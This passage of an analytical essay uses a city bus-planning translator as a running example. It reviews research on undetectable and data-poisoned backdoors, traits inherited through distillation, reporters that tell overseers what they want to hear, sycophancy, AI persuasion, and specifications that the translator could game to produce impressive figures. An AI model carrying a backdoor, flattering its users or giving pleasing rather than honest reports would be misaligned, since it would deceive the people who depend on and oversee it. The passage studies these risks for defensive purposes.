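Inspecting a finished model also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general result covers inspectors who can only query the model. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. An inspector with the weights might still notice the added machinery. They also have a result for inspectors who can see the weights and the training data, but they proved it only for certain simple networks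 that begin with a fixed layer of random weights, so it does not directly cover a language model trained in the usual way.

These theorems mean that an inspector who receives finished weights from an untrusted supplier can't promise that they would have found every possible backdoor. This applies to small models too, since the networks in the stronger result are simpler than any language model. The theorems don't show that any real translator has a backdoor.

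The ARC researcher reaches a similar conclusion using another part of cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it appears. Thompson, in his argument about compilers, also turned from the finished program to the process that made it.

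Watching the training process is hard too, because a backdoor can come from a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger, so it is unclear whether so few documents could plant something subtler, such as a preference for one bus company.

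An inspector who reads a sample of the data would probably miss them. Suppose that developers train the translator on 20 billion tokens, in 20 million documents, and that 250 of these are poisoned. If the inspector reads 10,000 documents at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{20{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 12\%$$

With 13 times as much data, the chance falls to about 1%. The inspector has a somewhat better chance with a small model trained on less data, but many developers now train small models on far more than 20 billion tokens.

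### What a translator could inherit from its teacher

Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. The translator would be a natural candidate, because few experts have written formal specifications for bus networks but a large model could write thousands of examples.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the outputs seem unrelated to those traits. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a student model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even though the researchers had filtered signs of it out of the data. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher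 and student came from different base models.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point is important. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $d$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J d$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce this difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Comparing the direction of that change with the teacher's gives

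$$d \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J d\right) = \eta\, \|J d\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, the calculation fails because the same change in weights no longer has the same effect in both.

A translator distilled from a much larger model would normally start from different weights than that model, so this hidden inheritance is unlikely. The risk is less clear when developers make the translator by cutting parts out of the larger model and training what is left on the original's outputs, because the translator then starts with some of its teacher's weights.

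Ordinary imitation doesn't depend on the starting point. If the teacher's examples leave out areas without recorded hospital trips, the translator will probably learn to leave them out too. If the teacher slightly favours one bus company across 10,000 examples, a reviewer may find each one reasonable, but the translator learns the preference from all of them together.

The teacher and its training data therefore belong in the city's trusted computing base, even if the city switches the teacher off before the translator starts work. The teacher may be too capable for its developers to claim that it is too weak to scheme, and making that claim about the translator would not cover a preference inherited from such a teacher. Choosing a teacher from a different model family would reduce the risk that the translator inherits hidden preferences, but the city would still need some reason to trust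 the examples.

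## What a weak translator can still do to its users

A translator that is too weak to scheme and has no backdoor can still mislead the mayor if its developers train it to give explanations that people like. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about AI systems that model their judges, and their main argument doesn't require the system to be powerful.

### When approval stops being good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between what people would want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge, such as checking whether a transit plan looks sensible to an official with an hour to read it. In their sense, a human model captures the procedures. They compare the result to exam preparation. A student's exam score reflects their knowledge fairly well if they study the material, but the more they study past exams, the more a high score reflects skill at passing exams.

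The audit is weaker when the system uses information about its judges to choose test designs, because people judge the designs by looking at them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 designs are good and that all 50 good ones look good. If the system has no information about the judges, perhaps 10 of the 50 bad designs look good by accident, so a design that looks good has a 50 in 60 (83%) chance of being good. If the system uses such information, perhaps 40 of the bad designs look good to equally careful judges, and the chance falls to 50 in 90 (56%).

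Leaving out human models doesn't make the audit completely independent. When developers reject odd designs and adjust the system until the oddities disappear, they also select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when people audit and debug the system, while a system that models people can apply it every time it compares two options.

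They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them, because the same knowledge shows which mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. An ordinary bug might turn the first kind of system into the second. For example, a program might predict which parts of a plan will confuse the mayor so that it can explain them. If a programmer reversed one sign, the program would start to favour the confusing parts and become harmful.

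### When only the translator models people

Dividing the work between two systems removes part of this problem. The solver looks for networks that meet the specification, and nothing pushes it to make a network look better than it is. If the mayor could read 43 lists of area numbers, her approval would be fairly independent evidence, but she reads a description written by the translator, which does model her.

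A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the mayor's approval be $A = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the quality of the network and $E$ is what the wording of the description adds. If both vary independently around zero and follow bell curves, the expected quality of a network that gets approval $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid A = a] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, a$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ measure how much quality and wording vary. If a fixed program describes several networks in the same format, $\sigma_E$ is small and approval mostly reflects quality. If the translator instead picks the most appealing of ten descriptions of one network, $\sigma_Q$ is zero, and higher approval is no evidence at all that the network is better.

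The translator can also affect the network, because it writes the specification. If its developers reward it whenever the mayor likes the finished plan, it may learn to write specifications that produce impressive figures. For instance, leaving out remote areas makes the average trip time look better. The solver would then produce the network requested, and the checker would approve it. The translator would have steered the solver's work towards the mayor's approval, even though the solver has no information about her.

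### Honest reports and pleasing reports

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a similar problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

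"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two ways the reporter might work. An honest reporter, which the paper calls a direct translator, puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. A pleasing reporter, which the paper calls a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer, so people will accept what it tells them. If the thief has fooled the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the pleasing one answers that it is safe.

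In the bus project, the mayor might ask whether everyone can reach the hospital. An honest translator would check the routes and answer that 14 areas have no connection. A pleasing translator would predict what she will conclude from the map, which shows a bold hospital line through the city centre, and answer yes.

Training may not distinguish an honest reporter from one that gives the answers its graders like. Developers can grade answers only where people know the truth, and on those questions both kinds of reporter give the same answers. If the graders make mistakes, training favours the pleasing reporter. Suppose they grade 1,000 answers and get 50 wrong because they trust any answer that comes with a map. An honest reporter would agree with them 950 times, but one that had learned their habits could agree all 1,000 times. The mistakes must be predictable, since no reporter could learn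 to copy random ones. Neither reporter needs a goal or a plan for this to happen.

Developers could try to favour whichever reporter is simpler, but Christiano and colleagues explain why this may not produce an honest one. The strategy assumes that honest reporting is simpler than simulating a person, which may stop being true as the predictor gets larger. The difficulty of simulating a person depends only on how people think, while the difficulty of honest reporting also depends on how the predictor represents the world.

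Other remedies have similar problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A pleasing reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit what the person saw.

Christiano and colleagues looked for worst cases and did not claim that ordinary training will produce a pleasing reporter. The translator also has an easier job than the diamond reporter in one respect, because it describes a finished list of routes and doesn't have to find out what another model knows. But the argument about complexity counts against pairing a weak translator with a powerful solver. A very good network might depend on dozens of carefully timed connections, and the translator would have to understand them to explain what a resident gains or loses. It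 could please the mayor with much less understanding, by telling her that average trip time has fallen by 30%.

### How training produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Many researchers attribute it to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the highly rated answers than among all the model's answers. For example, if 20% of the translator's explanations flatter the mayor but 30% of the better-rated half do, training the translator to imitate that half will push the rate towards 30%.

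Avoiding preference training may not solve the problem, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each major stage of training: pre-training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the size a translator might be. The tests measured whether a model agreed with the user's opinions, dropped a correct answer when the user argued against it, or was too eager to reassure people who asked for advice.

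In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning on examples was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The translator could therefore learn to flatter from its examples, before anyone asks the mayor to rate its work.

These results come from general-purpose training and don't show what would happen if developers rewarded a translator for pleasing one particular mayor. Later training was also not always harmless. One model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% after fine-tuning on examples to 93.5% in its final version.

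In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model, meaning one that has only been through pre-training, leaned towards an answer that someone in the question claimed was right. But base models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every version with further training gave in more often than its base model.

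The two studies partly disagree, since Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave in as well. This may be because Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, some with reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' plain objection gave no reason.

A mayor who objects to an answer would usually suggest another. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. If the mayor replies, "I think those areas do have a bus", a translator that behaves this way may agree even though it had clear evidence that they don't.

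### Flattery and model size

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true answer $a$ and a plausible false one $b$. The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the truth as

$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

and then added pressure towards the false answer. The model switches when the pressure lowers $S$ by more than its starting value. A model that gives the true answer a 90% probability starts at about 2.2, so pressure worth 2.5 reduces that probability to 42% and changes its answer. The same pressure on a model that starts at 99% leaves it at 89%, and it keeps the right answer.

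On average across the models, a false claim from an expert changed 55% of answers. The figure was 47% when the claim came from a user who was very sure of it, and 17% when the user was very unsure. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones were less likely to switch, partly because they favoured the true answer more strongly to begin with.

Instruction training made 17 of 23 models more robust than their base versions and six less robust. Five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Developers who choose a small translator because it is too weak to scheme may therefore get one that gives in more easily when the mayor is wrong.

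Other evidence on size is mixed. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested several small models that score images and found a strong tendency for the smaller ones to be more sycophantic. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early research found the opposite trend, with larger models repeating a user's preferred answer more often.

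Part of the explanation may be that the early research also asked about opinions. A larger model can draw on more facts to resist pressure from a user, but this doesn't help much when a question has no correct answer. The translator will face both kinds of question. Whether an area has a bus is a matter of fact, but whether a 40-minute wait is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion. Even the 3-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user about 92% of the time on questions of opinion.

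### Persuasion and model size

A translator might change the mayor's mind as well as flatter her by agreeing with what she already thinks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether language models can persuade people in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models, the smallest of which had 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and measured how far people's agreement with it moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

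Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Among models with the same conversational training, ten times as much computation in pre-training added about 1.8 points. At that rate, a translator trained with a hundredth of another model's computation would be only about 3.7 points less persuasive.

Training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The method also made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

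The result is weaker evidence about small models than it appears, because the small model wrote the replies but a large reward model, a version of GPT-4o, picked the best one each time. When the researchers instead trained the small model to copy successful conversations, which would have put the skill into its own weights, they found no significant gain. A small translator working alone may therefore be less persuasive than the main comparison suggests. But if the city used a larger model to choose the translator's most satisfying draft, the translator's weakness would protect the city much less.

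In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers.

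Speed and volume seem to explain most of this advantage. The models wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

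The experiments used leading models instructed to persuade, so they show what such models can do, not what a translator would do in ordinary use. The models' average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after a single conversation. But the mayor would talk to the translator repeatedly, often about matters she can't easily check. The city could limit the length of the translator's messages, although a shorter description of a bus network also leaves more out.

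### How well a weak model understands people

Small models probably understand people less well than large ones, so a translator too weak to plan a deception may also be too weak to predict what a mayor will overlook, which would make it less able to manipulate its users. But small models still learn a lot about people from human text, before anyone trains them to be helpful. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this, and suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on people's writing and videos.

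Yao and colleagues provide some evidence from models of a relevant size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All their base models gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, and ranked sources in the same order as the finished models did. This shows that models of this size can make basic distinctions about whom people consider credible. It doesn't show that they can predict which gap in a transit plan a particular official will miss, which is much harder.

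Influence may not require such predictions. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the people they were talking to, such as their initial opinions and their reasons. This added less than half a point to the models' persuasiveness on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. If detailed knowledge of a person helps so little, a translator's lack of it does little to protect users. A model can also pick up a habit that works, such as opening with the most flattering figure, just because training rewarded it.

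Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should model people either very well or not at all. A weak translator falls between the two, so it may be able to learn what pleases people but unable to notice what they forgot to ask for.

### What people lose by keeping a system ignorant of them

Some safety researchers think building AI systems that don't model humans is the wrong aim. When people watch how a system reasons and correct it, the system is likely to learn about them, because it has to satisfy their corrections. This oversight could make the system much safer, and developers would have to give it up to keep the system ignorant of people.

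These researchers also doubt that such a system could be very useful. They picture a vast range of possible behaviours, and each bit of information about what people want cuts that range in half. With 30 bits, a system could pick out one behaviour from about a billion. The most useful systems would obtain many bits and interpret them correctly, which amounts to understanding people well. Even so, the researchers favour steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

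The bus project already follows that advice, since the solver does engineering. If the city's planners dislike a network, they can correct the specification and leave the solver alone. This doesn't help if the solver itself is at fault, for instance if it keeps finding loopholes in the rules. Retraining it on the planners' reactions might fix the loopholes but would also teach it what planners notice. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some methods that rely on human feedback could use feedback from an algorithm instead. For the bus project, that could mean retraining the solver only on the results of automatic checks.

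The case for keeping human reviewers away is probably stronger for the solver than for the translator. The translator already has to know about people, so removing its reviewers would lose a lot of oversight while hiding very little from it. A powerful solver could do more damage with knowledge about people, and engineers can check much of its work without teaching it anything about their judgement.

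### What requests reveal to the solver

Even if nobody trains the solver on human reactions, its tasks will leak some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant think even abstract puzzles do this, especially if the designers tuned them to resemble human problems. They don't estimate how much a capable system could infer about people from such puzzles.

In the bus project, the largest source is the table of trips, which would have 399,424 entries for Laval. But the table reflects people's needs more than their judgement, and the solver wouldn't learn from it alone how to make a bad network look good.

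Revised specifications are more revealing. Suppose the mayor objects to a network because her own neighbourhood loses a stop, and the translator adds a rule to protect that stop. A solver that sees both versions could infer that someone cared about it. If the mayor then rejects five networks that are slow in the city centre but never complains about the outskirts, the solver might also infer where she looks. If she chooses one of eight networks at each of ten meetings and the solver learns which, her choices could give it up to

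$$10 \times \log_2 8 = 30 \text{ bits}$$

of information about her preferences. That is far less than the table contains, but it concerns how she judges.

The city can reduce this leakage by starting the solver afresh for each specification, with no record of earlier ones. A fixed format for the translator's output can also help if it leaves no room for comments such as "the mayor wants fewer complaints". But a translator that adds a special rule after every objection could increase the leakage, because it writes the mayor's reactions straight into the specification.

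Starting afresh doesn't remove the weaker selection pressure from the audit itself. If the city keeps asking for networks until the mayor likes one, it will tend to end up with a network whose flaws she doesn't notice, even if the solver has no memory of earlier attempts. Asking for fewer networks would reduce this effect, but it would also give people fewer chances to notice that the hospital trips are missing.

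## Making a weak translator useful enough

The translator turns a request into a specification and later turns the finished network into an explanation. A weak model needs more help with the first task because its mistakes there are hard to catch, while for the second, ordinary programs can compute many of the facts the mayor wants to know.

### A valid specification with the wrong meaning

Suppose the mayor asks that everyone be able to reach the hospital within 40 minutes, and the translator writes

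$$\forall i \in A:\; t(i, h) \le 40$$

where $A$ is the set of all 632 areas, $h$ is the hospital and $t(i,h)$ is the travel time by bus in minutes. This looks better than a rule based on the table of trips, because it includes areas whose residents have stopped travelling. Every symbol has a definition, both sides of the inequality are numbers, and the checker can evaluate the formula for any network.

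But suppose the function $t$ returns 0 when no route connects two places. An area without a bus then has a travel time of 0 and passes. If 20 outlying areas are 45 minutes from the hospital, the solver can meet the specification by finding them faster routes, which may be expensive, or by cutting them off, which saves money. The translator should have required a path as well:

$$\forall i \in A:\; \text{path}(i, h) \,\wedge\, t(i, h) \le 40$$

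*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of mistake in mathematics. Language models translated textbook statements into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. One statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The model's version is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Lean accepted the statement anyway, and one of two AI judges and one of three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

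### How often translations keep their meaning

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into formal statements. A statement compiles in Lean if its grammar is correct and its terms fit together, but it may still differ from what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues checked translations of 227 university-level statements for both compilation and faithfulness. They accepted a translation as faithful only if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. A majority of human reviewers agreed with this rule in 54 of 59 cases randomly sampled from another system's work.

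With one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced statements that compiled 23.8% of the time and were faithful 19.8% of the time. When the same model could search Lean's library, request drafts and read Lean's error messages, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% were faithful. Of the 67 statements that compiled but were marked unfaithful, human reviewers confirmed 54 as real mistakes.

The error messages accounted for most of the difference. On average they raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that failed the test of meaning. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear can easily remove part of the request. Among runs with error messages, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps gave faithful statements, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. The city could therefore have a person read any specification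 that took many steps.

Small models trained specially for this task did poorly. Three of them, at least two with about 7 billion parameters, each translated between 10.1% and 13.8% of the statements faithfully. *Mathesis* (2025) suggests that such models also do worse when the material changes. On its two measures of quality, Herald-7B scored 80% and 41% on one set of competition problems but 56% and 14% on Chinese university entrance questions.

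The newest large models do far better. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted about 83% from each. A further review by AI models classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors, so the true share of correct translations may be higher. However, nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, Opus 5.5 did part of the reviewing, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training.

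Large models look less reliable in other results. For *MechGeo* (2026), three experts read 200 geometry statements by Claude Opus 4.8 and initially judged 157 of them (78.5%) faithful. People also make translation errors. The annotators for *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one benchmark and 38.5% in another.

A small model might translate a bus specification better than a theorem about topology, because the specification needs less specialised notation. But a mayor's request often lacks the precise meaning that a textbook statement usually has.

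### What checks add to a small model

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) studies a task closer to the translator's. Its tool, Monty, turns an English description of what a piece of software should do into a condition that a machine can test. Monty uses a language model to generate five versions and discards any that are malformed. A model then describes each remaining version in English and compares the description with the request. If two plausible versions remain, Monty prompts the user about a case where they differ. If no version passes, it returns no result.

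They tried several models on 96 of these tasks. The counts below follow from their results.

| Model | Right on first attempt | Right with checks | Wrong with checks | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 72 | 72 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 87 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 88 | 7 | 1 |

Without checks, the small model would have given 24 wrong answers, compared with 9 for Opus. With checks, it gave 9 and Opus gave 7. The checks removed most of the small model's disadvantage in accuracy, but it was 15 times as likely as Opus to give no answer. For the city, this is a good trade-off if a planner can write the missing specifications by hand.

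The trade is much worse when a request is unusual. Liu and colleagues also prepared 66 requests that were incorrect or misleading about the software, which a faithful translator should still translate as written. Qwen2.5-Coder translated 11 correctly on the first attempt. With checks, it returned 22 results, 17 of them wrong. GPT-oss, a larger model, returned 62 results, 38 of them correct. Liu and colleagues think language models are biased towards conditions that look valid. If the mayor wants the night bus to take the longer way past the hospital, a small translator may specify the shortest route instead, because people usually want that.

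A program with access to the correct answers played the user in these experiments. A real mayor would sometimes answer Monty's questions wrongly or lose patience with them.

### Making results easy to check

Research on the return direction began with a different arrangement, in which a strong model explains its own answer and a weak one checks it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to judge each one did so more slowly and less accurately.

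They then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to estimate whether a solution $z$ to a problem $x$ was correct. A larger prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In its helpful role it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in its sneaky role for solutions that were wrong and convincing. After each round the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest tricks. An ideal verifier $v$ would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and satisfy

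$$\text{correct}(x, z) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, z) = 0$$

for every wrong solution, however carefully someone had written it to deceive.

Over several rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In one example, it made the mistake when turning words into an equation, which the translator also has to do.

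This legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the model trained to be checkable at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that these games reward clear reasoning more than true conclusions.

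Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite its solution. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver for accuracy, leaving it unchanged, and training a translator to present its answers in a form a smaller verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy with the translator was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method.

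This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't show that a weak translator can explain a strong solver. Kim and Lee built both from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the translator could probably follow most of the solver's reasoning. They also didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) later extended the idea to the intermediate reasoning of strong models, but that reasoning is in words, while the human-blind solver returns only lists of area numbers.

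A weak translator can avoid some of this difficulty by explaining less. It can report that the trip from area 214 to the hospital has gone from 35 minutes to 52 without knowing why a network is good. An ordinary program can calculate these times for every area, and the translator can then put the requested figures into a sentence. A second program can check the sentence against the figures, which prevents many false statements. But the translator may still choose the figures that please the mayor and leave out area 214.

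### Checking an explanation at random

The mayor could also test the translator's claims herself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes how a person can decide whether to accept a claim from a much more capable model without understanding the model's reasoning. The person checks small, randomly chosen parts of the claim against records that the model can't change. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule has $J$ requirements and breaks at least one, a random check exposes the problem with probability at least $1/J$, regardless of the model's arguments.

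Suppose the translator claims that all 632 areas can reach the hospital, but 14 can't. One random check finds an unserved area with a probability of 14 in 632, or 2.2%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the mayor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 14/632)} \approx 134$$

checks. More checks also give her more opportunities to make mistakes. If she misreads the timetable once in 100 checks and rejects the claim at the first apparent failure, a true claim would survive 134 checks only 26% of the time. The same trade-off appears in the mathematics of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, who found conditions under which several easy checks are better than one hard check. No people took part in their experiments, so the error rates of real reviewers remain unknown.

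A program could check the hospital claim for all 632 areas, so the mayor should save her effort for facts that no program can look up. She could call residents in randomly chosen areas and ask which hospital they use, in case the translator has picked the wrong one. Random checks work best on definite claims. They can't establish that a network is fair if people disagree about what fairness means.

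### Aids to translation and what each misses

Engineers can restrict the translator's language so that there are fewer ways for a request to go wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models could build conditions only from a list of approved functions, such as one that returns the length of a list. The city could approve a few dozen terms and have engineers inspect their definitions, including what $t(i,h)$ returns when there is no path. That would prevent the mistake with travel times. But the translator could still combine sound terms wrongly, and it couldn't express a need the terms don't cover, such as a bench for people who can't stand for long.

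A fixed form goes further by giving the translator only blanks to fill in. For the hospital request, these might be the destination, the longest acceptable trip, the time of day and the areas included. An ordinary program then turns the entries into a formula that engineers have already verified. A planner can read four entries much more reliably than a formula, which matters because even people who knew formal methods missed faults in the capture-the-flag experiment. But forms encourage people to ask for what the form offers. If the blank for areas defaults to "areas with recorded trips", many busy planners will probably leave it that way.

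A round-trip check translates the specification back into plain language so that the mayor can compare it with what she asked for. It is good at finding missing clauses. The model that writes the plain-language version shouldn't see the original request, or it may repeat the request instead of describing the specification. Liu and colleagues found that a model asked whether the two texts were equivalent was too sensitive to wording, so they had it match the texts clause by clause, repeated this eight times and averaged the scores.

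The hospital specification would pass this check. Its formula translates back to "every area can reach the hospital within 40 minutes", and the fault is in the definition of travel time, which the description doesn't mention. Similarly, one version of a condition in Monty crashed when it compared an empty value, yet its description matched the request perfectly and got the top score. Monty's test program caught the crash. The model that compares the texts can also approve pairs that don't match, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do in *FMC* (2025), a project that formalized competition problems.

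The translator can also show the mayor a worked case. In Monty, a program looks for an example on which two versions of the specification disagree and asks the user which outcome is right. For the hospital request, the translator could draw a small town with one area that has no bus and ask the mayor whether it meets her wishes. Her answer would settle the problem without her having to read a formula.

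The program can find this case only if one of the translator's versions requires a path. In Liu and colleagues' main set of 416 tasks, at least one of the small model's five versions was right in 338. In the other 78, all five were wrong, so no question about the differences between them could have led to a correct one. For the misleading requests, at least one version was right in only 19 of 66. The city could partly make up for this by showing a standard set of awkward cases for every specification, such as an area with no bus, a wheelchair user and a Sunday evening.

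Another easy test is to reword the request and see whether the specification changes. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid Lean for 21.7% of 658 problems in their original wording and 21.6% after rewording, but for only 16.9% in both, so the outcome differed for about one problem in ten. If the two specifications differ, the city knows that something needs attention. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the translator may make the same mistake both times.

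### Alignment as translation

The city can also limit the harm when all these aids fail, for example by requiring a trial with temporary stops before it builds anything. A long exchange about Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation* focused on whether such limits are enough.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines that computing power and data become so plentiful that software can predict the physical world in complete detail. People would still need a way to tell it what they want, because their wishes are about things like trees and people, while the software's model might contain only particles and fields. Wentworth thinks the central problem of alignment is translating between human concepts and the software's model.

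Wentworth goes through several ways to do the translation and finds a gap in each. People can write the low-level specification by hand, but this is slow and error-prone. Better tools would help, but building one that could define "tree" in physical terms would require solving most of the problem first. A system that learns from examples may generalise in ways people don't expect. Rewarding good translations requires some way to recognise them. Wentworth mentions paying one group to translate and another to translate back, as a round-trip check, but he had seen no compelling evidence that specifying rewards is easier than specifying the task.

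The remaining option is to have the AI translate, which he expects will happen eventually. Someone must first teach the AI what good translation is, and the AI can't help with this because it doesn't yet know what people want from it. He compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't know they are in a language lesson.

The comparison fits today's language models less well, since they have learned a lot about what people mean before anyone gives them a job. A developer can ask a model for a faithful translation and get something close to one. But in the bus project, the developers' examples and test scores still define what counts as a good specification. If the developers reward the translator for specifications that compile, they make a mistake in the step that Wentworth says they can't delegate.

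In the comments, a reader proposed making AI systems slow and their actions reversible, and guessed that this would eliminate about 95% of the problems. The reader suggested then using the improved system to help build a better one, and repeating the process. Wentworth replied that most of the value, and most of the danger, is in the remaining cases. He also doubted that the process could correct itself, because someone using a dictionary that is 95% accurate can't tell from it which 5% is wrong.

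Each has a point about the bus project. Roads and timetables change slowly, and the city can move a badly placed stop, so requiring slow, reversible changes sacrifices less here than in many uses of AI. But Wentworth is right that the translator can't find its own blind spots by translating more. The city needs other sources of information, such as complaints, counts of actual passengers, or a nurse who knows which patients miss their appointments. These could reveal the missing hospital trips even if the translator never does.

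### Keeping people out of the specification

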